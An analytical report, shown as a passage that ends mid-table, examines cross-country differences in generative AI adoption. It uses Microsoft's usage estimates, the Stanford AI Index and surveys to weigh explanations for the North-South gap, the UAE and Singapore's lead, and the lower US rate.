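Microsoft attributes the widening divide to limited access to reliable electricity, internet connections and digital skills in the South. Misra and colleagues treat these as a funnel. People without electricity can't normally get online, people who are offline have little chance to learn digital skills, and people without those skills find AI hard to use. Microsoft's figures for the two groups allow an estimate of how much each stage contributes to the divide. The last two columns show the share of people at one stage who reach the next.

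| Stage | North | South | North, share of previous stage | South, share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 98% | 89% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% | 92% | 74% |
| Digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 78% | 73% |
| AI use | 27.5% | 15.4% | 39% | 32% |

Dividing the North's share by the South's at each stage gives 1.10 for electricity, 1.24 for internet access, 1.06 for skills and 1.23 for AI use among people with skills. The product of these ratios is the overall ratio of 1.79. On a logarithmic scale, which lets the four contributions be added, electricity accounts for about 17% of the gap, internet access for 37%, skills for 10% and everything else for 35%. Electricity and internet access together account for just over half.

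The 10% figure for skills is uncertain. Microsoft presents its skills figures as shares of the population, but its source note describes them as data on internet users with basic information and data literacy skills. If 70.1% and 48.2% are shares of internet users, only about 63% of people in the North and 32% in the South have the skills. Skills would then be by far the largest barrier, and 49% of people with the skills in the South would use AI, compared with 44% in the North. The contributions of electricity and internet access are the same on either reading.

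This is an accounting exercise, not an experiment. Bringing electricity to a village would not raise AI use by the amount in the table, because places without electricity usually lack much else. The population shares and the adoption rate also cover different age groups. The barriers explain the size of the gap better than its recent growth. The gap can widen even if electricity access in the South does not get worse, because the same percentage growth adds more to a higher starting rate.

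Electricity matters most in the poorest places. According to World Bank data cited by Campus Technology, more than 90% of people worldwide have access to electricity, but the share is much lower in low-income economies and parts of sub-Saharan Africa. Access figures are also a poor guide to power cuts, so a household with a connection may still struggle to keep a phone charged or a router running.

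Internet access sets a firmer limit. About 5.5 billion people were online in 2024, according to International Telecommunication Union figures in the same article, and the people hardest to connect live mostly in lower-income and rural regions. Misra and colleagues report that only 27% of people in low-income countries have reliable access. If those people used AI at the same rate as internet users in the North, roughly 30%, the adoption rate would still be only about 8%. Better or cheaper chatbots can't raise use much in such countries until more people are online.

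### Cost and availability

People also need a device, and they have to pay for data and sometimes for the AI service. A phone is enough for asking a chatbot questions, though long documents and programming are easier on a computer. Microsoft's adoption estimates can't be used to isolate the effect of device prices, because Microsoft calculates them partly from the number of computers in each country.

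The spread of DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot, is the closest thing to a test of how adoption changes when the price of a good AI service falls. DeepSeek released its model under an open licence and made its chatbot free on the web and on phones. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, and attributes this to the chatbot having no subscription fee and not requiring a credit card.

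Price only partly explains DeepSeek's popularity in Africa. Huawei and other Chinese companies promoted it there and worked with telecom operators to build it into their services. ChatGPT already had a free version, but DeepSeek offered a stronger model for free. Its popularity doesn't show how many of its African users were new to AI and how many switched from another chatbot. No African country is among the 15 where Microsoft found AI use growing fastest, which suggests that free access alone hasn't produced a surge. However, Microsoft's data largely miss people who only use phones, so a surge among them might not appear.

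In some countries, people can't get certain AI services at any price. DeepSeek has an estimated 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Microsoft notes that in DeepSeek's strongest markets, US services face restrictions or foreign technology is hard to get. Belarus and Russia are also among the fastest growers, which fits the idea that people there were waiting for a chatbot they could use. The obstacle in these countries is largely political, so faster internet would not remove it.

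### Language

A chatbot that writes poorly in someone's language is less useful to them, even if it is free and their connection is good. Microsoft names better support for local languages as one of the main drivers of growth in AI use in Asia. It points to rising scores on MMMLU, which tests AI models on the same knowledge questions in 14 languages other than English. Its strongest examples are South Korea and Japan, where use rose as models improved in Korean and Japanese.

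This evidence is missing for most of the other fast-growing countries. The 14 languages include Korean, Japanese and Spanish, the main languages of South Korea, Japan and El Salvador, but not Thai, Lao, Khmer, Vietnamese, Mongolian, Turkish, Persian, Russian, Kazakh, Kyrgyz or Uzbek. Models have probably improved in many of these, but the test Microsoft cites can't confirm it. The test does cover Hindi, Bengali, Indonesian, Swahili and Yoruba, yet none of the countries where those languages are widely spoken made the list. Even for South Korea, Microsoft credits government policy and a craze for AI-generated images in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli as well as language, and its figures don't separate the three causes.

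Comparing countries that share a language gives a rough idea of how much of the gap has other causes. Spain had an adoption rate of 41.8% in the second half of 2025 and Bolivia 11.6%, although Spanish is the most widely spoken language in both and chatbots handle it well. English is an official language of both Ireland, at 44.6%, and Nigeria, at 9.3%. Many Bolivians and Nigerians speak other languages at home, so the comparison is imperfect, but gaps of 30 points or more are too large for language to be the main reason. Better models in Khmer or Yoruba would help only people who are already online.

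## The United Arab Emirates and Singapore: use far above what income predicts

The AI Index 2026 contains two different adoption rates for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The text gives 54% in the chapter highlights and again in the discussion of income, but a chart on the next page gives 64.0%. Microsoft, which made the estimate, also gives 64.0%, and this is the correct figure for the second half of 2025. The 54% is probably a typing error. It doesn't match the rate for the first half of the year, which was 59.4%, and it would rank the UAE second behind Singapore, while the chart puts the UAE first. Singapore's rate is 60.9%, which the text rounds to 61%.

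Both rates have risen since then, and the UAE has pulled away from Singapore.

| Period | UAE | Singapore | UAE's lead | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 59.4% | 58.6% | 0.8 points | Norway, 45.3% |
| Second half of 2025 | 64.0% | 60.9% | 3.1 points | Norway, 46.4% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 70.1% | 63.4% | 6.7 points | Norway, 48.6% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 73.3% | 64.3% | 9.0 points | Ireland, 49.9% |

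The first three rows are Microsoft's figures, and the last comes from news coverage of its September 2026 report. Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) and InfoQuest both give 73.3% for the UAE and 64.3% for Singapore, and Aletihad's *مايكروسوفت* (2026) gives the same figure for the UAE. The 70.1% in IT之家 is the repeated first-quarter rate mentioned earlier. The 73.3% figure is also consistent with InfoQuest's report that South Korea had the largest gain of the quarter, at 3.5 points, because it puts the UAE's gain at 3.2 points.

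Income explains little of the high adoption in the UAE and Singapore. In the first half of 2025, the 18 other economies with a GDP per capita above $40,000 had an average adoption rate of about 34%. The UAE and Singapore were each about 25 percentage points higher, a slightly larger gap than the 23 points between those 18 economies and the poorest group, with GDP per capita below $5,000. The UAE is further from the trend line than Singapore because it has a higher adoption rate and a much lower GDP per capita, roughly $50,000 compared with $90,000.

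Between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the odds of using AI (users per non-user) rose by 88% in the UAE, 27% in Singapore and 30% worldwide. Singapore therefore already led most other countries when Microsoft's series began, and AI use there has since grown at about the global rate. An explanation for the UAE has to account for its recent growth as well as its high level of use.

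### Talent and jobs

Neither country's rate of AI use is a good guide to how many AI researchers it has. The UAE has about 3,090 AI authors and inventors in Zeki's data, or roughly 28 per 100,000 inhabitants. Singapore has 109.5 per 100,000, just behind Switzerland.

| Measure | UAE | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate, second half of 2025 | 64.0% | 60.9% | 28.3% |
| AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people | about 28 | 109.5 | 64.8 |
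| Job postings that ask for AI skills, 2025 | 2.87% | 4.69% | 2.56% |
| Private AI investment, 2013–25 | $4.2 billion | $9.1 billion | $757.3 billion |

But the UAE is gaining AI workers quickly. According to LinkedIn data in the AI Index, the share of its LinkedIn members who count as AI talent grew by 121% between 2019 and 2025, the fastest growth in the data. The UAE also gained a net 4.40 AI workers through migration for every 10,000 LinkedIn members, second only to Luxembourg.

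These figures are consistent with the small number of authors and inventors. LinkedIn defines AI talent more broadly than Zeki does, so an engineer who moves to Dubai to build a bank's chatbot adds to LinkedIn's count but probably not to Zeki's. The 121% is also a growth rate, so it doesn't mean the UAE is ahead in the share of its workforce with AI skills.

Singapore's 4.69% in the table is the highest share of job advertisements asking for those skills among the countries tracked by Lightcast, a company that collects such advertisements. Hong Kong is second at 3.48%, and the UAE is seventh, only slightly ahead of the United States. Demand for AI specialists may therefore partly explain Singapore's high use of AI, but it cannot explain why people in the UAE use AI at more than twice the American rate.

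The investment row understates the UAE's spending on AI, because Quid's data cover private deals and credit them to the country of the company receiving the money. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, is a founding partner in Stargate, the American data centre venture announced in January 2025. The data count MGX's investments in American AI companies under the United States, if they include them at all.

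### What the two governments did

In October 2017 the UAE appointed Omar Al Olama as minister of state for artificial intelligence, the first such post in the world, and that year it also launched a national AI strategy for nine priority sectors. Microsoft argues that this head start made AI familiar, because the government had been using it in public services for five years when ChatGPT appeared. Microsoft also credits regulatory sandboxes (supervised schemes for trying out products before full rules apply), special visas for AI specialists, and guidelines based on broad principles.

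This account is plausible but weakly supported. Microsoft's references for the strategy, the sandboxes and the visas are all pages on the UAE government's website, which are evidence that the programmes exist but not that they raised AI use.

Other countries that announced AI strategies early have much lower adoption rates. Canada and Japan announced theirs in March 2017, before the UAE, and Finland followed later that year. In the second half of 2025, the adoption rate was 35.0% in Canada, 19.1% in Japan and 27.3% in Finland. An early strategy is therefore not enough to produce a rate like the UAE's 64%. The UAE might have carried out its strategy better, or put more of it into services that residents use every day, but Microsoft gives no figures that would show this.

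The UAE's better-known projects came later, and most are poor explanations for its high rate:

- **Falcon** is a family of language models from the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi. The institute released Falcon 40B in May 2023 and the larger Falcon 180B that September, both with weights that anyone can download. In February 2024 it announced a foundation with $300 million to support open models.
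- **Abu Dhabi's digital strategy**, announced in January 2025, commits 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) for 2025 to 2027. It aims to put AI into all of the emirate's government services.
- **School teaching** in AI began in the 2025–26 school year, from kindergarten to grade 12 in government schools. The government announced it in May 2025.
- **Stargate UAE** is a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and its partners also announced in May 2025. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The plan was for the first 200 megawatts to start running in 2026.

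Falcon made the UAE one of the countries that build language models, but Microsoft's method counts visits to services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, so it misses developers who download Falcon and run it privately. The school programme started after adoption in the UAE had reached 59.4%, and the adoption rate excludes most of the pupils because they are under 15. Most foreign residents also send their children to private schools.

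Stargate UAE also came too late. Even when the cluster is running, its location will matter little to chatbot users, because people in Dubai can already use models that run in data centres abroad. OpenAI said the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide" under the partnership. Some news outlets took this to mean that every resident would get a free ChatGPT Plus subscription, which the announcement did not promise.

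Abu Dhabi's digital strategy is the best candidate of the four because AI use grew quickly after it began in early 2025. But it covers only one of seven emirates, and using a government service that includes AI may not count as using one of the 19 products in Microsoft's data.

Singapore's policy has been less conspicuous. The government published its first national AI strategy in November 2019 and a second in December 2023, which aims to triple its AI practitioners to 15,000. That December it also put S$70 million (about US$52 million) into language models for Southeast Asia, which led to the SEA-LION models. The February 2024 budget added more than S$1 billion (about US$740 million) over five years for computing, talent and industry. Most of this money is for people who build AI or bring it into companies. Singapore also subsidises courses for adults through its SkillsFuture programme,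 and these are more likely to reach ordinary users.

Companies in Singapore do not appear to be unusually well organised for AI. Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026) reports on a Microsoft survey in which 24% of AI users in Singapore thought their leaders were clearly aligned on AI strategy, compared with 26% worldwide. Yet 66% of AI users in Singapore said they were producing work they couldn't have produced a year earlier, compared with 58% worldwide. These are workers' own judgements, but they suggest that AI use in Singapore owes at least as much to employees as to their managers.

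### Trust and "governance support"

Aletihad (2026) reports that Microsoft attributes the UAE's progress to digital infrastructure, skills and governance. Governance here refers to the strategy, sandboxes and guidelines described above. This is Microsoft's explanation for the ranking, not a result from the AI Index. In the passage on the adoption ranking, Stanford HAI says that the UAE exceeds what its GDP per capita would predict, but gives no measure of governance and doesn't say why the UAE is ahead.

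The phrase could also be mistaken for a poll result about public support. The closest figure in Microsoft's account comes from the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, an international opinion survey by a public relations firm. About 67% of respondents in the UAE trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. The question was about trust in AI, not approval of how the government regulates it.

Trust may well encourage people to try AI, but people who already use it and find it helpful will also tend to trust it more. Microsoft says that Western European countries have the same average level of trust as the United States. Yet Ireland, France and Spain all had adoption rates above 40% in the second half of 2025, 13 to 16 points higher than the American rate of 28.3%. If trust can't explain that gap, it is hard to be confident that it explains the UAE's lead.

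### A young, migrant and urban population

Nearly nine in ten residents of the UAE are foreign nationals, and most came there to work. Many are young professionals with office jobs in fields such as finance, trade and technology, where chatbots are useful. They also often work in a second language, so a chatbot can help them write emails in English. The makeup of the population could therefore raise AI use considerably, even without any AI policy.

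Qatar and Kuwait are a useful test of this idea because both are rich, almost entirely urban and dependent on migrant workers. Qatar has about the same share of foreign residents as the UAE and a higher GDP per capita, but its adoption rate was 38.3% in the second half of 2025. Foreigners make up about two-thirds of Kuwait's population, and its rate was 19.1%. Saudi Arabia, which is much larger and has a smaller share of migrants, was at 26.2%. By the second quarter of 2026, according to Al Bayan, Qatar had reached 43.5% and Saudi Arabia 31.4%, both still at least 29 points behind the UAE. A migrant workforce may help, but it is not enough by itself to bring a country's rate near 64%. The kind of migrant matters too, and Dubai, as a regional business centre, probably attracts more office workers than Kuwait does.

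Youth is an even weaker explanation. The UAE's median age is in the low thirties, but the median age of Singapore's residents is above 40, higher than in the United States. Having few pensioners doesn't directly raise the adoption rate either, since only the age mix between 15 and 64 matters.

Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* gives US adoption rates of 32.9% in metropolitan counties, 21.7% in counties around smaller towns and 16.2% in rural ones. Singapore has no countryside to pull its average down, and the UAE has little. But if people in either country used AI at the American metropolitan rate, national adoption would still be only about 33%.

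Counties with more residents aged 18 to 24 have a rate of 28.6%, compared with 20.3% elsewhere. Adding that 8-point difference to the metropolitan rate gives about 41%, which overstates the combined effect because many of these counties are also metropolitan. Urban living and youth could explain some of the gap between the UAE or Singapore and a typical rich country, but most of it would remain.

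Averages for metropolitan counties hide some exceptional places. Microsoft says that AI use in a few counties with college towns, such as Williamsburg in Virginia, rivals the highest national rates. This suggests that the right mix of residents can produce very high use in a small area. Singapore is a city of about six million people that statistics treat as a country. If a ranking listed Boston, San Francisco or Paris separately, several such cities might come close to it.

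People need internet access to use AI, but once nearly everyone is online, access can't explain why one country's usage rate is 30% and another's is 60%. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore both have near-universal access and fast mobile networks, and it is much cheaper to wire a city than a country with remote villages. But Denmark and South Korea are also almost completely online, and their usage rates were 28.7% and 30.7% in the second half of 2025.

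### How far the measure could be wrong

Microsoft's method could exaggerate AI use in both countries, mainly through its treatment of phones. If D is the desktop estimate and m is the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, the calculation described earlier comes to

adoption rate = D + mD − mD²

If Microsoft observed the same desktop use in two countries and estimated 30% for both, their adoption rates could still differ because of the adjustment for mobile traffic. A country with 0.6 times as much mobile as desktop traffic would have a rate of 42.6%, close to France's, while one with 1.5 times as much would have a rate of 61.5%, close to Singapore's. Microsoft's published data don't show how much of the lead held by the UAE and Singapore comes from this adjustment.

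The assumption behind the phone step is especially doubtful in the UAE. The country has many construction workers, cleaners, drivers and domestic workers, who often have a phone but no computer. Microsoft has to infer their AI use from that of people with Windows PCs, who are more likely to work in offices.

A simple calculation tests this assumption. Suppose that half the working-age population does manual or domestic work. Even if every other adult used AI, nearly 47% of those workers would also have to use it for the national rate to reach 73.3%. If 90% of the other adults used it, the figure would be about 57%. Use that high is possible, since chatbots on phones can translate and answer questions by voice, but it would be surprising. Only a survey that included these workers could settle the question. The same problem should inflate Qatar's rate too, so it doesn't readily explain why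 the UAE is so far ahead.

Population figures are a smaller source of error. The UAE's population has been growing quickly, and an out-of-date total would make the rate too high. If the total were 4% too low, a true rate of 70% could appear as nearly 73%. Visitors might also inflate the rate. Singapore, a country of six million, had about 16.5 million visitor arrivals in 2024, or nearly 1.4 million a month. If Microsoft assigns a laptop to the country where it was active, visitors' laptops would be counted but their owners would be missing from the population total.

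Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the UAE. It has committed $15.2 billion there for 2023 to 2029, including a $1.5 billion stake in G42, which is building Stargate UAE. When it announced the $15.2 billion, Microsoft cited the UAE's first place in Microsoft's own ranking and described US export licences that allow it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more Nvidia A100 chips to the country. Four days after the second-quarter ranking came out, *Microsoft unveils huge spending expansion in Middle East* (Hale, 2026) reported further multi-billion-dollar spending in the Gulf.

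None of this is evidence that Microsoft has adjusted the figures, and the company uses one formula for all countries. It pledged $17.5 billion to India in December 2025, more than its total for the UAE, yet India's adoption rate in its data is only 15.7%.

Outside evidence supports Singapore's position better than the UAE's. Singapore also ranks high in the Claude and ChatGPT data described earlier, while the UAE's first place rests mainly on Microsoft's telemetry. People in both countries very likely use AI much more than the world average. It is much less certain that nearly three-quarters of all working-age people in the UAE, including those without computers, use it.

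### What a larger country could copy

A larger country could copy most of these policies, since sandboxes, clear guidelines, visas for specialists and AI in public services don't depend on a country being small. But the evidence that they caused the UAE's high rate of AI use is weak, so the case for copying them has to rest on their own merits. Training adults and improving everyday public services are the most promising because they reach people who might use AI but don't yet. Appointing a minister or building a large computing cluster is less obviously connected to how many people use a chatbot.

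Some of these policies are harder to carry out in larger countries. According to Aletihad, Microsoft aims to train one million people in AI in the UAE by 2027, including more than 250,000 students and educators and over 55,000 government employees. That is about 9% of the UAE's population. The same share of the US population would be around 30 million people, spread across thousands of school districts and local governments that make their own decisions.

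A large country can't copy other advantages, such as being a single city or choosing most of its adult population through work visas. It could still compare its big cities with Singapore and its rural areas with one another, which would show more clearly than a national ranking where policy might help.

France may be a more useful model. It has about 68 million people, a large rural population and the lowest GDP per capita of the 20 richest economies in Microsoft's data, yet its adoption rate was 49.6% in the second quarter of 2026. Spain, with 49 million people, was at 44.2% a quarter earlier. Both rates are well below Singapore's, but neither country is a city-state, so their gap with the American rate is harder to attribute to size.

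## The United States: first in building AI, 24th in using it

American AI companies received $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, which was 83% of the world total and 23 times China's. The AI Index also attributes 50 notable models that year to American organisations and lists 5,427 data centres in the country, though this figure doesn't account for their size and many of them do work other than AI. But Microsoft estimates that 28.3% of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of 2025, which put the United States 24th.

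The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to, because investment data measure money going into companies, and the largest American AI companies sell worldwide. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round, about a seventh of the US total, and people in Dublin can use its chatbot as easily as Americans can. Microsoft points out that leadership in innovation and infrastructure does not by itself lead to wide use.

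Investment is also a poor predictor of AI use within the country. Companies in California received $218 billion in 2025, more than three-quarters of the US total, while those in Maryland received $427 million, or about 0.15%. Yet Maryland had a higher adoption rate in early 2026, at 36.5% compared with California's 34.1%, according to Microsoft estimates reported in *America's new AI map shows something surprising* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

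The rank of 24th is also better than it sounds, because Microsoft's ranking covers 147 economies. The United States is in the top sixth, with an adoption rate 1.7 times the world's 16.3%. Stanford HAI's description of the country as "in the lower half of the global adoption ranking" is true only of its chart of the top 30.

Small differences can move a country several places. Denmark, Germany, Poland, Taiwan and the United States ranked 20th to 24th in late 2025, with only 0.4 points between Denmark and the United States. The US fell from 23rd to 24th because South Korea rose from 25th to 18th, not because Americans used AI less.

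| Period | US adoption rate | US rank | World rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 26.3% | 23rd | 15.1% |
| Second half of 2025 | 28.3% | 24th | 16.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 31.3% | 21st | 17.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 33.0% | 21st | 18.8% |

Microsoft itself published the 31.3% rate and the 21st place. The second-quarter figures are less certain because they come from IT之家, whose article contains the outdated rate for the United Arab Emirates mentioned earlier. MediaPost said in its headline on that quarter that the US had stalled. This fits the unchanged rank but not the rate, which rose by 1.7 points. Since the first half of 2025, AI use has grown by about 25% in both the United States and the world.

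### What the 53% figure measures

One of the AI Index's highlights is that generative AI "reached 53% adoption in three years". The figure covers only US adults aged 18 to 64, though many news outlets reported it as a share of the world's population. It comes from a survey by the economist Alexander Bick and colleagues, which Harvard's Project on Workforce publishes in an online tracker. Stanford HAI calls the figure "population-level adoption" without naming the population, and the age range appears only in a footnote to the chart.

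A worldwide rate of 53% would mean about 4.3 billion users, or more than 70% of everyone with internet access. ChatGPT, by far the largest consumer AI product, had about 900 million weekly users in February 2026 (New Kerala, 2026). The worldwide figure to use is Microsoft's 16.3% of working-age people in late 2025, or roughly 870 million.

The American reading fits the Index's other numbers. Stanford HAI reports that the share of US adults using generative AI rose from 48% to 56% between 2025 and early 2026, and the number of users from 95 million to 115 million. Dividing the number of users by the share of adults gives a population of about 200 million in both periods, close to the number of Americans aged 18 to 64.

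The 53% and the 28.3% therefore describe the same country in the same year, but they measure different things.

| | Survey by Bick and colleagues | Microsoft's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US result | 53% | 28.3% |
| What counts as use | A person's own report of using generative AI | A visit to one of 19 AI services |
| Population | Ages 18 to 64 | Ages 15 to 64 |
| Period | All survey rounds in 2025, combined | Second half of 2025 |
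| Method | Questionnaire | Usage data, scaled up to the whole population |
| Best use | Level and growth of use in the United States | Comparing countries |

The difference in age ranges explains almost none of the gap. Even if no Americans aged 15 to 17 used AI, including them would lower the survey result only to about 50%. Comparing the same period makes the gap slightly larger, because Microsoft's average for the two halves of 2025 is 27.3%. The rest must come from what counts as use and how each team measures it.

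Occasional users probably account for much of the gap between survey results and Microsoft's estimate. Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users how much they would accept to give up all generative AI tools for a month. The median in 2025 was $3.40, so half of users put very little value on a month of access. Someone who asks a chatbot a question on their phone every few weeks would probably tell an interviewer that they use AI. Microsoft could easily miss them because it directly observes mainly Windows desktops and tablets, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes.

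The survey's estimate could also be too high. Some people may count reading the AI summaries in search results as using AI, and people who answer online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than people who don't. The wording of the question also matters a great deal. In a Pew Research Center survey cited by Misra and colleagues, only 23% of US adults had used ChatGPT, but that survey is older, covers a single product and includes retired people.

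The survey and Microsoft's estimate agree more closely on growth. The survey's figure rose by 17%, from 48% to 56%, and Microsoft's rose by 19% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Either can therefore be used to track American use over time, but mixing them is misleading. Comparing the survey's 53% for the United States with Microsoft's 64.0% for the United Arab Emirates would show a gap of 11 points, while Microsoft's figures for both countries show a gap of nearly 36.

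The 53% also supports the Index's claim that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. That comparison depends on the starting dates, which the chart sets at 1981 for computers (the IBM PC), 1995 for the internet (its opening to commercial traffic), and 2022 for generative AI (ChatGPT). Generative AI also had an advantage because most people already owned a device that could run it.

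### The 13-point shortfall

Computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who formerly led the Allen Institute for AI, examined the American rate in GeekWire. He puts the United States about 13 points below the trend line on the Index's chart of adoption against GDP per capita, the largest gap of any wealthy country. The predicted rate for a country with America's income is therefore about 41%. Etzioni notes that access can't explain the gap, because Americans can use the same tools as everyone else, on the same day and usually for free.

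Whether the American gap is the largest depends on the choice of trend line. Switzerland's GDP per capita is nearly $20,000 higher than America's, but its adoption rate is only 6.5 points higher. On a straight line that rises by more than about 0.35 points per $1,000, Switzerland is further below the trend than the United States. Misra and colleagues use a log-linear curve, which is flatter at high incomes, and on that curve the American shortfall is clearly larger than Switzerland's.

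The size of the gap is uncertain for the same reason. Income barely predicts how the richest countries rank, so a line fitted to all countries is a weak guide to where the United States should be. Another approach is to compare it directly with other rich economies. In the first half of 2025, adoption averaged about 34% in economies with a GDP per capita above $40,000, excluding the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which was about eight points above the American rate.

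Denmark is also below the trend line. Its rate was 28.7% in late 2025, almost the same as America's, but its income is somewhat lower, so its shortfall is smaller. By early 2026 the United States had edged ahead, at 31.3% to Denmark's 31.2%. An explanation specific to America, such as its politics or its size, would not account for Denmark's shortfall.

### Public wariness

Etzioni acknowledges that the AI Index gives no reason for the American gap, but he finds hints elsewhere in it. Only 33% of Americans think AI will improve their work, and 31% trust their government to regulate it, the lowest share of any country surveyed. He concludes that American workers expect AI to make their jobs worse. The 33% figure doesn't establish that, since people who don't expect an improvement may expect no change.

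He also argues that American companies are deploying AI more slowly than companies in China or Europe. AI use did grow more slowly in North America in the latest year, but it is about as common there as in the other two regions. In the survey by the consultancy McKinsey that the Index uses, 90% of respondents in North America said their organisation used AI in 2025, compared with 91% in Europe and 88% in Greater China. The North American figure rose by eight points in a year, while the figures for Europe and Greater China rose by 11 and 13 points from lower starting levels.

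If wariness held back AI use, places and groups with more favourable views should use it more. Lichtenberg sees this pattern in the 2026 Axios Harris poll, in which 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. He notes that Texas, Utah, Nevada and Georgia have high adoption rates, and calls them some of the most Republican states.

The pattern does not hold at either end of the ranking. The District of Columbia (40.6%) and Maryland (36.5%) have the highest rates and vote heavily for Democrats, while West Virginia, one of the most Republican states, has the lowest at 20.8%. Nevada and Georgia are closely divided between the parties. The poll also measured how opinions had changed, not whether people liked AI, so a group could have become more positive and still be the more sceptical one.

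College students are another counterexample. Microsoft observes that they are among the most vocal critics of AI's risks, yet college towns have some of the highest rates of AI use in the country. Students can dislike what AI may do to society and still use it for coursework. Western Europeans trust AI no more than Americans do, yet several of their countries have far higher rates of use. There is little evidence that wariness explains the national shortfall, though it may keep some Americans from using AI.

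### Uneven use within the country

Microsoft attributes part of the shortfall to uneven use within the United States, where the rate in metropolitan areas is about twice that in rural areas. Juan Lavista Ferres, who leads the Microsoft lab behind the figures, told Lichtenberg that a big gap remains after adjusting for age, income and other demographic differences.

The gap between metropolitan and rural counties can't explain much of the national rate because few Americans live in the rural ones. If the whole country had used AI at the metropolitan rate, the national figure would have been 32.9% instead of 31.3%, and the United States would have ranked 19th instead of 21st. That would make up 1.6 points of a 13-point shortfall. Other countries have rural areas too, so a fair comparison would adjust their rates as well.

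AI use is low by international standards even in the leading states. Maryland would rank 17th in the world if it were a country, just ahead of Sweden. The District of Columbia, which is rich, entirely urban and full of office workers, would rank only 11th. State figures vary a little between news reports, but not enough to affect the comparison. Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026) gives Maryland 36.3%, followed by Utah at 35.7% and Texas at 35.3%.

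AI use also varies among cities. According to Axios (2026), 28.4% of working-age people in Minnesota's metropolitan counties use AI, compared with 13.1% in its rural counties. The metropolitan rate is 4.5 percentage points below the national average for metropolitan counties, so Minnesota's rural population only partly explains why the state ranks 38th.

The county figures are less reliable than the national one. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Diffusion US Technical Report* that many counties have few Microsoft users in the data, and that internet addresses are an imprecise guide to where people are. Their statistical model therefore also uses information about neighbouring counties, the state and the makeup of the local population. Where a county has little data of its own, its estimate partly reflects the model's prediction for similar places.

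This affects both the rural gap and the most striking local results. Adjusting the rural gap for age and income is less convincing if the model already used demographic data to produce the estimates. Williamsburg, Virginia, has the highest rate of any county or equivalent area, at 73.7%, but it is a small college town where devices assigned to the wrong place could change the rate substantially. The broad urban-rural contrast is more credible because it averages over thousands of counties.

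### Undercounting

Microsoft may undercount AI use in the United States more than elsewhere. The company infers the behaviour of Mac owners from that of Windows users, and Macs are more common in the United States than in most countries. If Mac owners, many of them students and professionals, use AI more than Windows users do, the American estimate is too low.

For a rough estimate of this error, suppose that 30% of American computers are Macs and their owners are one and a half times as likely to use AI as Windows users. The US rate for late 2025 would then be about 32.5% instead of 28.3%, which would put the country 17th if other countries' rates stayed the same. If Mac owners were twice as likely to use AI, the rate would be about 37%. Macs could therefore explain a good part of the shortfall, but not the whole gap between the US rate and the survey's 53%.

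Surveys in other countries also suggest that the United States does better than Microsoft's ranking implies. More than a third of people across the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, used generative AI in 2025, according to CX Network's *Generative AI used by more than one third of people across OECD*. The figure was 41.1% among people with jobs, which is a fairer comparison for a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. At 53%, the United States would be well above that average, whereas Microsoft's rates place it 20th among the OECD's members. But the surveys use different questions and samples, so the 12-point difference is weak evidence at best.

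The undercount can't be proportionally the same everywhere. If Microsoft's rates were half the true level in every country, 122% of Singapore's working-age population would use AI. Web traffic also shows little sign of a large undercount there. OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* divides the estimated number of visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites by a country's whole population. The result for Singapore in January 2026 was 63%, close to Microsoft's 63.4% for that quarter, while the average across the countries covered was 28%. The traffic estimates have biases too, and the two measures divide by different populations, but Singapore's true lead over the United States could well be smaller than the 32 points in Microsoft's data.

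Better measurement is unlikely to move the United States near the top. A separate ranking of AI adoption, reported by New Kerala, put Singapore first, the United Arab Emirates second and the United States 20th. Undercounting is still the best supported of the three explanations, because it has a plausible mechanism and a survey also suggests it. It probably exaggerates the American shortfall without accounting for all of it.

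### Heavy use by fewer people

The United States scores 3.62 on Anthropic's Claude usage index, higher than Canada, the United Kingdom and France, which all rank above it in Microsoft's ranking.

The American score is also about what income predicts. US GDP per working-age person is roughly six times the world average, which corresponds to about 3.5 times the use at Anthropic's elasticity of 0.7. This assumes that a country with the world's average income would score about 1, which is only approximately right. These figures show no shortfall like the one in Microsoft's data.

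Claude is an American product with many programmers among its users, so the United States might score well for reasons that don't apply to AI in general. But the two results are compatible if a fairly modest share of Americans use AI and some of them use it a great deal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' experiment supports this. In early 2026, the median American user valued a month of generative AI at $11.40, while the average was $125, so a minority of users get most of the value.

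## Sub-Saharan Africa's small share of AI publications

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 16% of the world's people but 0.83% of the AI publications from 2024, the smallest share of any region in Stanford HAI's data. The publication counts in the table are each region's share multiplied by the world total of 257,890, and the populations are also for 2024.

| Region | Share of all AI publications | Share of those with a known region | Publications | Population | Publications per million people |
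|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia and the Pacific | 26.42% | 42.2% | 68,100 | 2.39 billion | 29 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 13.52% | 21.6% | 34,900 | 0.93 billion | 38 |
| South Asia | 8.25% | 13.2% | 21,300 | 1.97 billion | 11 |
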